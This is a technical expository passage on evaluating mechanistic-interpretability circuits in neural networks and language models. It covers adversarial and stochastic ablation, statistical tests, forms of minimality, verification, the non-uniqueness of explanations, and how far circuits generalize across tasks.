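Their case study shows the difference between explaining an output and forcing one. They identified units from a few Chinese prompts and held their activations fixed while Gemma-2-2B completed English sentences. The continuation was in Chinese 89.4% of the time, compared with 60.4% when they used examples in the prompt instead. This is good evidence that the units can control the output language, but it does not establish how the model chooses a language without intervention. To test that, one would hold the units at their original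 activations and, separately, ablate them to see whether the original output disappeared.

### Ablating random and worst-case subsets

One remedy for misleading circuits is to ablate different subsets of the units outside the circuit, instead of ablating them all at once. Suppose the logit difference is 3, and two units outside the circuit contribute +2 and −2 to it. Removing both leaves it at 3, so both appear irrelevant in the standard test. Removing only the first lowers it to 1, and removing only the second raises it to 5. An algorithm that chooses what to ablate can find a circuit that passes the standard test by removing important units whose effects cancel.

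*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) counts a part of a model as unimportant on a given input only if the output stays the same however much of that part is removed, alone or with any selection of the other unimportant parts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues apply this standard to a language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the originals. Because they scale these pieces down, they don't have to choose whether to replace activations with zero, an average or a value from another prompt.

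Each piece c has an importance g between 0 and 1 on a given input, which a second network predicts. In a test, the piece is multiplied by a number m in the range

g ≤ m ≤ 1.

A piece with importance 1 must stay at full strength, while one with importance 0 can have any strength from nothing to full. The model's output should stay nearly the same for every permitted combination of strengths. There are far too many combinations to test, so Bushnaq and colleagues sample them in two ways. Stochastic ablation draws the strengths, m, at random. Adversarial ablation uses gradient ascent to find strengths that change the output as much as possible.

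The standard circuit test checks for baseline sufficiency, stochastic ablation checks for probabilistic sufficiency, and adversarial ablation approximates a check for robust sufficiency. Certified circuits go further by proving that the output holds over a continuous range of values.

To show why the stricter standard is needed, Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with a separate piece for every input in the dataset. Each piece reproduces the model's output on its own input and counts as unimportant on all others. This decomposition is only a lookup table and reveals nothing about the model, but it passes perfectly if the test always removes every unimportant piece. It fails if some of those pieces stay on, because they interfere.

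The nonsense circuit would also fail, because the test permits leaving everything outside the circuit running, and the intact model does not output "when". But the stricter test might not detect every misleading circuit from the replication. In sentences with one male and one female name, a rule that matches the first name's gender gives the same pronoun as a rule that picks the opposite of the second name's gender, so the output could stay the same however much of the model is running. Telling these rules apart requires sentences for which they give different pronouns.

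Passing the adversarial test is hard even for a decomposition trained to do so. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the output moved from the original model's, using the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

The decomposition held up fairly well under a short adversarial search, but a longer one found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces that completely changed the output. Even without an adversary, keeping only the pieces with nonzero importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, its level about 12% of the way through training.

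It is unclear how much robustness to demand. Inactive parts of a network produce slight random interference, and a strong enough adversary can combine it to change the output. A test that strict could reject a description accurate for all practical purposes. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this in their evaluation by making the adversary use the same settings for a whole batch of inputs, so it cannot exploit each input's noise separately. They suggest requiring enough robustness to withstand the ablations someone would realistically perform. They also think it very unlikely that circuits found by learning on-off switches would survive adversarial ablation, and the replication gives this prediction some support.

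### Comparing a circuit with random ones

A recovery score of 87% is hard to interpret without knowing what other circuits would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* with statistical tests of six circuits. Two came from compiled transformers with known algorithms, one for reversing a sequence and one for computing the proportion of "x" tokens. The other four were the IOI and docstring circuits, an induction circuit that repeats an earlier sequence, and a "greater-than" circuit in GPT-2 small. The greater-than circuit completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

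Three of their tests are deliberately strict. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. The independence test checks whether performance without the circuit is statistically unrelated to the full model's performance. For the minimality test, the researchers add a random path to the circuit and compare the effect of removing a connection from that path with the effect of removing each original connection. If removing an original connection has no more effect than removing an added one, the circuit contains something unnecessary.

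| Circuit | How often it outperforms the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled (both) | Identical performance | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The docstring result is unclear because Shi and colleagues list it as a pass in their main results but say in an appendix that fewer than half of the circuit's connections matter significantly more than random ones. They could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth in the IOI circuit, without making either match the model less closely.

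Failing the equivalence test does not count much against a circuit, because the test measures how often the circuit does worse than the full model and ignores by how much. A circuit that always recovered 99% of the logit difference would fail. Failing the independence test is more informative because it means that the rest of the model still carries information relevant to the task, as we would expect for IOI, given its backup heads. Passing these tests is weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit passes when the data do not reveal a difference or a dependence, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss one.

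They also compared each circuit from a trained model with 100 random ones, and the trained models' circuits are clearly not arbitrary. The IOI and greater-than circuits matched the model significantly better than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. The induction and docstring circuits matched it significantly better than random circuits with 30% of the connections.

Removing circuits gave less consistent results. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random connections from the rest of the model. But for IOI and greater-than, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model with replacement activations from a corrupted prompt, though not with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

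Random circuits are also a weak comparison for a circuit that an algorithm has optimised. The best of millions of candidates will beat 100 random circuits even if no candidate is the model's mechanism. A fairer comparison repeats the whole search in a setting where there should be nothing to find, much as the nonsense task does. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this with a statistical test that treats the labels within each pair of examples as interchangeable, reruns the selection procedure, and checks whether the original result is unusually good. A significant result does not show that the selected set is minimal or the only one that works.

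This objection is weaker against the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues did not optimise a set of switches for accuracy, and their evidence includes attention patterns in the intact model as well as the recovery score.

### Predictions about the intact model

Researchers can also test a circuit without ablation, by using it to predict how the full model will behave. Gao and colleagues did this with a circuit that determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. As they interpret it, one attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text. A second head then checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

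If this is right, the model should make mistakes on long lists, because the same number of opening brackets spread over more tokens gives a lower average. The full model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. It also closed a simple list with too many when the researchers put extra opening brackets in a comment before it. Pruning could not have caused these errors, since they occurred in the unpruned model on kinds of input that the pruning algorithm had not used.

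Long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability, which have different weights and no identifiable circuit of this kind. The prediction is therefore stronger evidence that the model averages over the text than that it uses the particular units in the diagram.

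## Minimal explanations and how many of them there are

When several circuits pass the same tests, researchers usually prefer the smallest. It is easier to read, and if a circuit works without a unit, that unit seems not to belong in the explanation. But "minimal" can be defined in several ways, and even under a strict definition, circuits with no units in common can qualify.

### Four strengths of minimality

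Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four kinds of minimality. They start from any pass-or-fail test of whether a circuit behaves like the model, such as a recovery score above some threshold. From weakest to strongest, a circuit that passes is

- quasi-minimal if it contains at least one unit whose removal makes it fail,
- locally minimal if removing any single unit makes it fail,
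- subset-minimal if removing any unit or group of units makes it fail, and
- cardinally minimal if no circuit with fewer units passes.

Their example is a network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes. It uses the operation XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 when exactly one of two values is 1, so that x ⊕ x is always 0. The nodes are

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0.

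The output is the XOR of all six nodes. The two copies of x₁ cancel, and so do the two copies of x₁ ⊕ x₂, which leaves x₂. A circuit is a subset of the nodes, and it passes if the XOR of its nodes equals x₂ for all four possible inputs.

Of the 64 subsets, 16 pass. Eight contain v₁, together with both or neither of v₂ and v₃, and both or neither of v₄ and v₅. The other eight omit v₁ and contain exactly one node from each of those pairs, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Half of the 16 are the same circuits as the other half with v₆ added, which changes nothing.

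| Strength | Circuits that qualify | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | All that pass | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Those without v₆ | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | {v₁}, {v₂, v₄}, {v₂, v₅}, {v₃, v₄}, {v₃, v₅} | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | {v₁} | 1 |

The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} shows why local minimality is weak. Removing any one of its nodes changes the output, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which preserves the output on its own. Hadad and colleagues present {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} as only quasi-minimal, but by their definition it is also locally minimal, because removing any one of its five nodes makes it fail. The circuit {v₁, v₆} is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal.

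Subset-minimal circuits can have no nodes in common, as with {v₁}, {v₂, v₄} and {v₃, v₅}. These three also work differently, since v₁ carries x₂ and the two pairs recover it from x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₂. Each reproduces the output perfectly when run alone, and removing any one of them from the full network makes the output 0 for every input, so all three would get perfect scores for recovery and completeness. The smaller size of {v₁} is not evidence that the network relies on it more. In the full network, flipping any one of the first five nodes flips the output.

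### What each strength costs

Stronger kinds of minimality take more work to reach. The cost depends on how many circuits a search has to test, as the edges of GPT-2 small illustrate:

| Strength | Procedure | Tests for n units | For 32,491 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Binary search | About log₂ n | 15 |
| Locally minimal | Repeated passes through the units | Up to about n²/2 | 528 million |
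| Subset-minimal | One pass, if the test is monotonic | n | 32,491 |
| Cardinally minimal | Trying every subset | 2ⁿ | A number with 9,781 digits |

The binary search comes from Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, who also introduced quasi-minimality. It puts the units in some order and removes the first half. If the circuit still passes, the search removes more, and otherwise it puts some back. It stops when it finds a point where removing one more unit makes the circuit fail. This is fast, but the remaining units may include many that the circuit doesn't need.

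A search for a locally minimal circuit goes through the units one at a time, drops each one the circuit doesn't need, and repeats until a full pass drops nothing. In the six-node network, the search removes v₆ and then stops, because removing any other single node changes the output. This leaves five nodes, although one would have been enough.

The search gets stuck because the test is not monotonic. A test is monotonic if adding units to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. Here {v₁} passes and {v₁, v₂} fails. With a monotonic test, a necessary unit stays necessary as the circuit shrinks, so trying to remove each unit once is guaranteed to produce a subset-minimal circuit. Ordinary ablation tests are not guaranteed to be monotonic, because a model can contain units that work against the behaviour, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

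The smallest circuit is hard to find even with a monotonic test. Hadad and colleagues use a shortcut based on blocking sets, which are groups of units whose removal from the full model makes it fail. Under a monotonic test, every circuit that passes must include at least one unit from each blocking set, just as a sufficient set of input features must include one from each contrastive explanation. Finding the smallest set with a unit from every blocking set is also hard in general, but existing software often does it quickly. Even a partial list of blocking sets gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, some of the circuits found in a single pass matched this bound, which proves that no smaller circuit passes the test.

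Bassan and colleagues proved that, unless some widely held beliefs in complexity theory are wrong, no algorithm can quickly find the smallest sufficient set of input features for every network with ReLU activations, a common kind that sets negative values to zero. The problem is NP-complete when the other features are fixed at a baseline. The robust and probabilistic versions are harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete and NPᴾᴾ-hard, respectively). In the robust version, even checking a single candidate set is difficult because the other features can take so many values.

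Finding a set that is only approximately the smallest is also hard. For the baseline and probabilistic versions, it is NP-hard to guarantee a set within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, where n is the number of features and ε is any positive number. With 10,000 features and ε = 0.1, that factor is about 4,000. For the robust version, it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to guarantee a set within a factor of n^(1/2−ε). These are worst-case results, and Bassan and colleagues note that they do not directly limit the running time of methods that give no guarantee. But they mean that when such a method returns a small set, there is usually no practical way to tell how much smaller it could have been.

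### Guarantees over continuous ranges

Most circuit tests compare the circuit with the model on a finite list of inputs, using one replacement value for each ablated activation. A slightly different input or replacement might give a different result. Hadad and colleagues replace these spot checks with proofs that cover whole ranges. They define two guarantees, in which f_G is the model's output, f_C is the circuit's, and δ is the largest difference they allow:

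- A circuit is input-robust if |f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in a small region around some reference inputs, while the units outside the circuit stay at fixed values.
- A circuit is patching-robust if the same bound holds at each reference input, while the units outside the circuit take the values that the model gives them on any input in a stated region.

To prove input robustness, they join the model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verification program then computes how far apart the two outputs could be anywhere in the region. For patching robustness, the model runs on a second input and passes its activations to the units outside the circuit.

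They applied this method to four vision networks that are standard in research on verification. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, GTSRB of German traffic signs, CIFAR-10 of small photographs and TaxiNet of runway images for steering an aircraft. For comparison, they ran the same search with an ordinary test that checked only the sampled images:

| Network | Units in the network | Average size, ordinary circuit | Average size, input-robust circuit | Share of ordinary circuits that were robust | Average time to find a robust circuit |
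|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The ordinary search took less than a second, but most of its circuits stopped matching the model on some inputs very close to the images they came from. When the replacement values varied, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation still matched the model. Adding a few units usually fixed this.

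Robust circuits get much larger as the region grows. On MNIST, when Hadad and colleagues let each pixel vary by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average robust circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons. On CIFAR-10, the patching-robust circuits had 65.6 of the 72 filters on average. Circuits this large leave out so little that they hardly explain anything. Verification programs also cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models, and transformers are especially difficult for them.

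The guarantees also matter for minimality. Hadad and colleagues prove that a test is monotonic if it requires both kinds of robustness and the patching region contains the input region. Their proof assumes that a single input in the region can produce any mixture of activations from different inputs in the region. Real networks will seldom satisfy this assumption exactly, as the mixed activations in tests of the IOI circuit illustrate.

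A guarantee of this kind, however strict the range, shows that a circuit is good enough but doesn't rule out others. The six-node network has five subset-minimal circuits, and all of them match the network on every possible input.

### How many explanations one small network has

Statisticians call a model identifiable if only one setting of its parameters could fit the data. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in a similar sense, with only one explanation of a given behaviour meeting the usual criteria. They call two explanations incompatible if both describe the same behaviour at the same level of detail but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

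To find out, they had to list every candidate explanation, which is feasible only for tiny networks. They cite work by Adolfi and colleagues showing that enumerating all the circuits in a complex model is computationally intractable. They therefore trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output to compute XOR, and searched it in two ways.

In one search, which started from circuits, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as a separate network, with everything else deleted, and kept the 85 that computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates such as AND, OR and NOT. An interpretation divides each neuron's activations into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1. It must be consistent, meaning that each gate gives the right value for the values of its input neurons. The circuits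 had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

The other search started from algorithms, in this case two logical formulas for XOR. The researchers looked for groups of neurons that could correspond to each formula's intermediate steps. They accepted a mapping from steps to neurons if copying a step's value from one run into another always changed the network's output just as it changed the formula's. Both formulas had perfect mappings, 159 in total, even after the researchers discarded any mapping contained in another.

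The researchers then repeated the experiment with many networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the other search. The counts for the larger networks are underestimates because the researchers had to skip circuits that used most of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

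Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per network fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, with no clear trend beyond that. Presumably a network with more tasks has less spare capacity for alternative ways of computing each gate.

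They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It had two layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three, and they found 3,209 circuits in the small final part alone. The full network has at least that many, since the earlier layers can always be kept whole. This shows that a large network trained on real images can have many circuits, but the researchers found them in a section about as small as the XOR network.

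### Whether one of them is the true one

Even if 45,000 explanations pass a test, there may still be a fact about how the network computes XOR. The test may be too easy, or many of the explanations may be equivalent.

Some of these explanations are clearly nearly equivalent. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. One neuron in it is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are. If only the highest activation level counts as 1, the neuron computes NOR ("neither input is 1"), and if the middle level counts as 1 too, it computes NAND ("the inputs are not both 1"). Both descriptions are correct but incomplete. A fuller description that covers both is that the neuron's activation falls as more inputs are 1.

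The 24 interpretations contain only six different ways of drawing such lines. They otherwise differ only in what a gate would do with combinations of values that never occur. For example, a neuron is "A or B" in one interpretation and just "A" in another, where A is the NAND value and B is the NOR value. These could differ only if B were 1 while A was 0, which is impossible because B is 1 only when both inputs are 0, and then A is also 1.

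Stricter criteria would eliminate other candidates. The search that started from circuits required only that a circuit give the right answers when it runs alone. The test from Bushnaq and colleagues, described in the previous section, requires the output to stay the same whichever of the supposedly unimportant parts are left on. In the six-node network, {v₁} fails this test as soon as v₂ is left on, and the other four subset-minimal circuits fail in similar ways. Only the full network and {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} pass, so the stricter test selects a single minimal circuit, which happens to correctly describe the network as combining five nodes. The test is also monotonic, so one pass through the nodes can find this circuit.

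The same test cannot always single out one circuit. If the output is min(1, a + b) and both units are active, then {a} passes whether b is on or off, and {b} passes whether a is on or off. Rival circuits can arise from cancellation, as in the XOR example, or from redundancy, as here. Stricter ablation can expose cancellation, but when circuits are redundant, neither is the only correct one, and an accurate explanation has to mention both.

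Comparing outputs on more inputs is a less promising way to choose among circuits. A later series of experiments tried this with an XOR network with two neurons in each of its two hidden layers. Several circuits again computed XOR perfectly. The researchers compared the circuits' logits with the network's instead of just their answers, added noise to the inputs, and tried inputs far outside the training range, such as 0 and 10. The two best circuits remained too close to separate. In a second network, trained with almost no noise, the circuits did differ, but one did better under noise and another on distant inputs. Some circuits also got answers right that the full network got wrong, which makes them worse explanations of the network.

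Méloux and colleagues also consider preferring the simplest explanation, but in their experiments this still left more than one, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to give a causal reason for leaving any part out. They also cite a proposal, inspired by neuroscience, to trust explanations that pass many different kinds of test.

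They raise the possibility that no criterion will be enough to single out one explanation. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, so no experiment can decide between them. The comparison is imperfect because researchers can read and change every activation in a network, and two circuits that name different neurons will usually predict different effects from changing one of those neurons. The comparison fits better when two explanations describe the same activations in different terms, as with NOR and NAND.

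A pragmatist would reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets us predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute about a method that searches for directions in a network's activations. Makelov and colleagues had warned that changing activations along such a direction can activate a normally dormant pathway, so that the explanation misrepresents how the model works. Wu and colleagues answered, among other things, that the explanation still let people predict and manipulate the model's behaviour.

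This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't make all the rivals equally good. Someone who explained the six-node network by {v₁} would expect removing v₂ to have no effect, but removing it changes the output for half of the inputs. A pragmatist who wants to control the network should reject this explanation for the same reason a realist would. The two disagree only about explanations that make the same predictions for every intervention of interest, and the choice between those matters little in practice.

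It is harder to say whether results from such small networks tell us much about language models. Language models are far larger, which should increase the number of explanations, but they also use the same units for many tasks, which should reduce it. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not arise in larger models, but argue that anyone who thinks so should explain why.

### Interchangeable circuits in language models

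It does not seem to disappear, at least in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one task from five Pythia models. The prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. Because the words are unrelated in meaning, the researchers could change them without changing the task. They used words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and a mixture of all four. For each model and each of these five conditions, they ran the circuit search three times on fresh samples.

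The search, called ACDC, goes through the model's connections and drops each one whose removal barely changes the output. The circuits it found looked specialised. Those from the same band overlapped slightly more than those from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words were bigger.

Makou and colleagues found that the connections that appeared in only one band were not specialised for that band. Adding them to the connections that all five conditions shared improved accuracy on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on the band they came from. In the four larger models, the connections that at least three of the five conditions shared were enough to recover 99% of the full circuits' accuracy. These shared connections include nearly all of a well-known copying mechanism built from previous-token heads and induction heads.

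Circuits also varied between repeated runs of the search in the same band. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three runs. Yet a circuit's accuracy on data from another run was within 2% of its accuracy on its own data. Makou and colleagues conclude that each run finds one of many interchangeable circuits, and that finding two different circuits is not evidence of two mechanisms.

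Ablating whole units instead of connections would have hidden the differences. It also raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because it kept connections that the search had rejected.

These are not 75 minimal explanations, however, because ACDC makes a single pass with a test that need not be monotonic, which can leave many unnecessary connections in its circuits. Makou and colleagues estimate that half or more of a circuit's connections may be unnecessary, so these connections could account for much of the variation between circuits. The circuits are also not fully interchangeable. In the four larger models, circuits from the same band and from different bands gave the same answer on only 83% to 93% of individual prompts.

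### Searching for every minimal circuit

If a behaviour has several minimal circuits because the model is redundant, the natural remedy is to find all of them. Standard reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, is poorly suited to this. If the program receives the same reward for any circuit that passes, removing unnecessary units does not increase the reward. If the reward also includes a penalty for size, the program keeps returning the smallest circuit it has found.

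Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, reward the program for a group of proposals together. Under a monotonic test, a circuit that passes also certifies every larger circuit that contains it. Each proposal earns credit for the circuits that only it certifies:

credit of Sᵢ = μ(circuits that contain Sᵢ but no other successful proposal).

Here μ is the probability of drawing such a circuit at random when each unit is included with probability 0.7. Suppose there are three units and the proposals {a}, {a, b} and {b, c} all pass. {a, b} gets no credit because {a} already certifies everything that {a, b} does. {a} gets credit for the circuits that contain a but not b, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. {b, c} gets credit for the one circuit that contains b and c but not a, which is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. The program therefore learns both to remove unnecessary units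 and to look for alternatives.

Tsui and colleagues first tested this on logical formulas with 14 variables, for which they knew all the minimal sufficient sets, about 18 per formula. Their method found 67% of these sets, while the best alternatives found 24% and a standard method with a size penalty found only one or two sets.

They then applied it to Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model with 476 attention heads and MLP blocks, on ten subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. A circuit passed if replacing everything outside it moved the model's predictions less than 20% as far as replacing the whole model did. For three of the subjects, they show every circuit that the method recovered:

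| Circuits found | Median size | Units used by at least one circuit | Units used by all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 55 | 189 | 7 |
| 10 | 67 | 230 | 15 |
| 8 | 49 | 136 | 10 |

A researcher who found only one of the 14 circuits for the first of these subjects would have listed about 55 units, only seven of which appear in all the other circuits. It is therefore risky to call a unit essential just because it appears in one minimal circuit. The seven shared units are better candidates, although a circuit that the search missed might not include some of them.

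The circuits in these families are only locally minimal. Tsui and colleagues checked that each circuit fails the test when it loses any single unit, but not that it fails when it loses several. Because the test on Qwen3 is not monotonic, a circuit could still pass after losing several. The circuits also did much worse on new questions from the same subjects, averaging 0.38, while passing on the original questions required more than 0.8. On this scale, a circuit scores 1 if it predicts exactly as the full model does and 0 if it does no better than replacing every unit. Some of the variety may therefore come from fitting a small set of prompts in different ways, not from redundancy in the model.

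## How far an explanation of one output carries over to others

An explanation's scope is the range of inputs for which it holds. An explanation of one output, such as the choice of "Mary" in one sentence, covers a single prompt. An explanation of a task covers a family of prompts, and researchers usually obtain it by averaging over many examples. An explanation of the whole model covers every input, as when someone trains a small decision tree to imitate a large classifier. Tsui and colleagues' circuits in Qwen3 had a narrow scope.

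### Precision and coverage

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed explanations that specify which other inputs they apply to. An anchor is a rule about the input that almost guarantees the prediction. For a model that rates "This movie is not bad" as positive, the anchor is the pair of words "not" and "bad". The model will almost always rate a sentence containing both words as positive, and the rule does not apply to sentences missing either one.

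Let x be the original input, f the model's prediction, and z a random variation on x. A rule A that x satisfies has

precision = P[f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A]

coverage = P[z satisfies A].

Precision is another name for the probabilistic version of sufficiency. Ribeiro and colleagues required a precision of at least 0.95 and, among the rules that qualified, preferred the one with the widest coverage. They had already used both terms in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), where coverage meant how often people think they can predict a model and precision meant how often those predictions are right.

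The classifier that outputs 1 when at least two of a, b and c are 1 shows how the two measures pull against each other. Suppose all three features are 1, and fair coin flips determine the variations:

| Rule | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| a = b = c = 1 | 1/8 | 1 |
| a = b = 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| a = 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| No conditions | 1 | 1/2 |

Dropping the condition on c doubles coverage without making the rule less accurate. Dropping the condition on b as well doubles coverage again, but the rule is then wrong a quarter of the time.

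Both numbers depend on which variations are used. If b were 1 in 95% of them, the rule a = 1 would have a precision of 97.5% and would count as an anchor. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced words with similar words of the same part of speech, so their anchors are not guaranteed to hold for other kinds of text.

Readers of attribution scores cannot tell where the scores apply. The word "not" gets a positive score in "not bad", so a reader might wrongly expect it to have a positive influence in "not good" too. Circuits have the same problem. The diagram of the IOI circuit includes no test for whether it applies to a new sentence, so the best guide to its scope is the set of prompts the researchers chose.

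### Units that recur and units that are specific

One way to test whether a circuit covers a task is to extract a circuit from each example and measure how much the circuits overlap. Li and Subramani did this with 1,000 examples from each of six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard ARC science questions. They studied five models of roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They ran every experiment with two kinds of unit, first attention heads and whole MLP blocks, which they call components, and then single MLP neurons. In both cases they scored the units with EAP-IG and RelP.

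The circuit Cᵢ for example i was the top-scoring 10% of units. The task circuit S was the set of units that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. Two measures then describe S:

reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating another task's circuit.

If an example's circuit has 20 units and 15 of them are in S, its reuse is 75%. A specificity gap near 0 means that removing a task's own circuit reduces performance on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit does.

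| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Components recur from example to example but are barely specific to the task, while neurons are far more specific but seldom recur. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they replaced zero ablation with mean ablation. Reuse does depend on the cutoff, and when a component had to appear in every example's circuit, average reuse under EAP-IG fell to 38.5%.

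The result for components is less surprising given what the circuits contain. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. EAP-IG scored these blocks so highly that a typical circuit had about 24 components, almost all of them MLP blocks. The circuit for addition, for example, contains most of the MLP blocks and little else. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22, so high reuse and low specificity follow almost automatically.

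In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six task circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text. Another seemed to attend to whatever mattered for the task, with 34% of its attention on the digits in the addition task and 47% on the names in the IOI task.

Except for addition, the components found in only one task's circuit were not specific to that task. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive components damaged other tasks about as much as their own, or more. The neuron circuits also had an exception, since ablating the one for IOI left accuracy on IOI unchanged.

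The attribution method also affected which components were in a circuit more than the task did. Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of units in both circuits by the number in either. At the component level, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. EAP-IG's tendency to select MLP blocks probably explains much of this. Even so, someone who knew only which components were in a circuit could guess the method more easily than the task.

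High reuse does not show that a model has learned the task. Li and Subramani followed a sixth model, OLMo-2-1B, through its training. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion of about 4 trillion tokens, when the model still performed close to chance on most of the tasks.

### Variants of the same task

An average over examples can also combine several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed two tasks in equal parts and searched for one circuit with EAP-IG. The tasks were addition and "entity binding", which asks what is in a particular box after a list such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C". These are the recovery scores in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for circuits with 5% of the model's edges:

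| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit worked on both tasks even though neither single-task circuit worked on the other task. Almost all of its edges (98%) came from the single-task circuits, which suggests that the search had merged two mechanisms. A high recovery score on a varied set of prompts is therefore no evidence that the model handles them all the same way.

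To test whether this happens within a task, Rai and colleagues wrote several variants of each task and tested each variant's circuit on the others. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit scored lower than the target variant's own circuit by more than resampling the test prompts could explain. For IOI, they tested seven pairs of variants in each of three models. Both circuits transferred in 3 of these 21 pairs, only one did in 14, and neither did in 4. Across all four tasks, both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

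For Rai and colleagues, the best evidence that a model handles two kinds of prompt with different mechanisms is that the circuit for each kind fails on the other. In indirect object identification (IOI), this happened in all three models when letters replaced the names, as in "Person X and Person Y". But the failures were partial. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on letter prompts, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. On name prompts, the letter circuit scored 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit.

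Success in only one direction is harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that the two may partly overlap. The scores for GPT-2 small suggest another possibility, that the search simply found a better circuit on some variants:

| Circuit found on | Right name first | Right name second | Three names | Passive | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
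| Right name first | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Right name second | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
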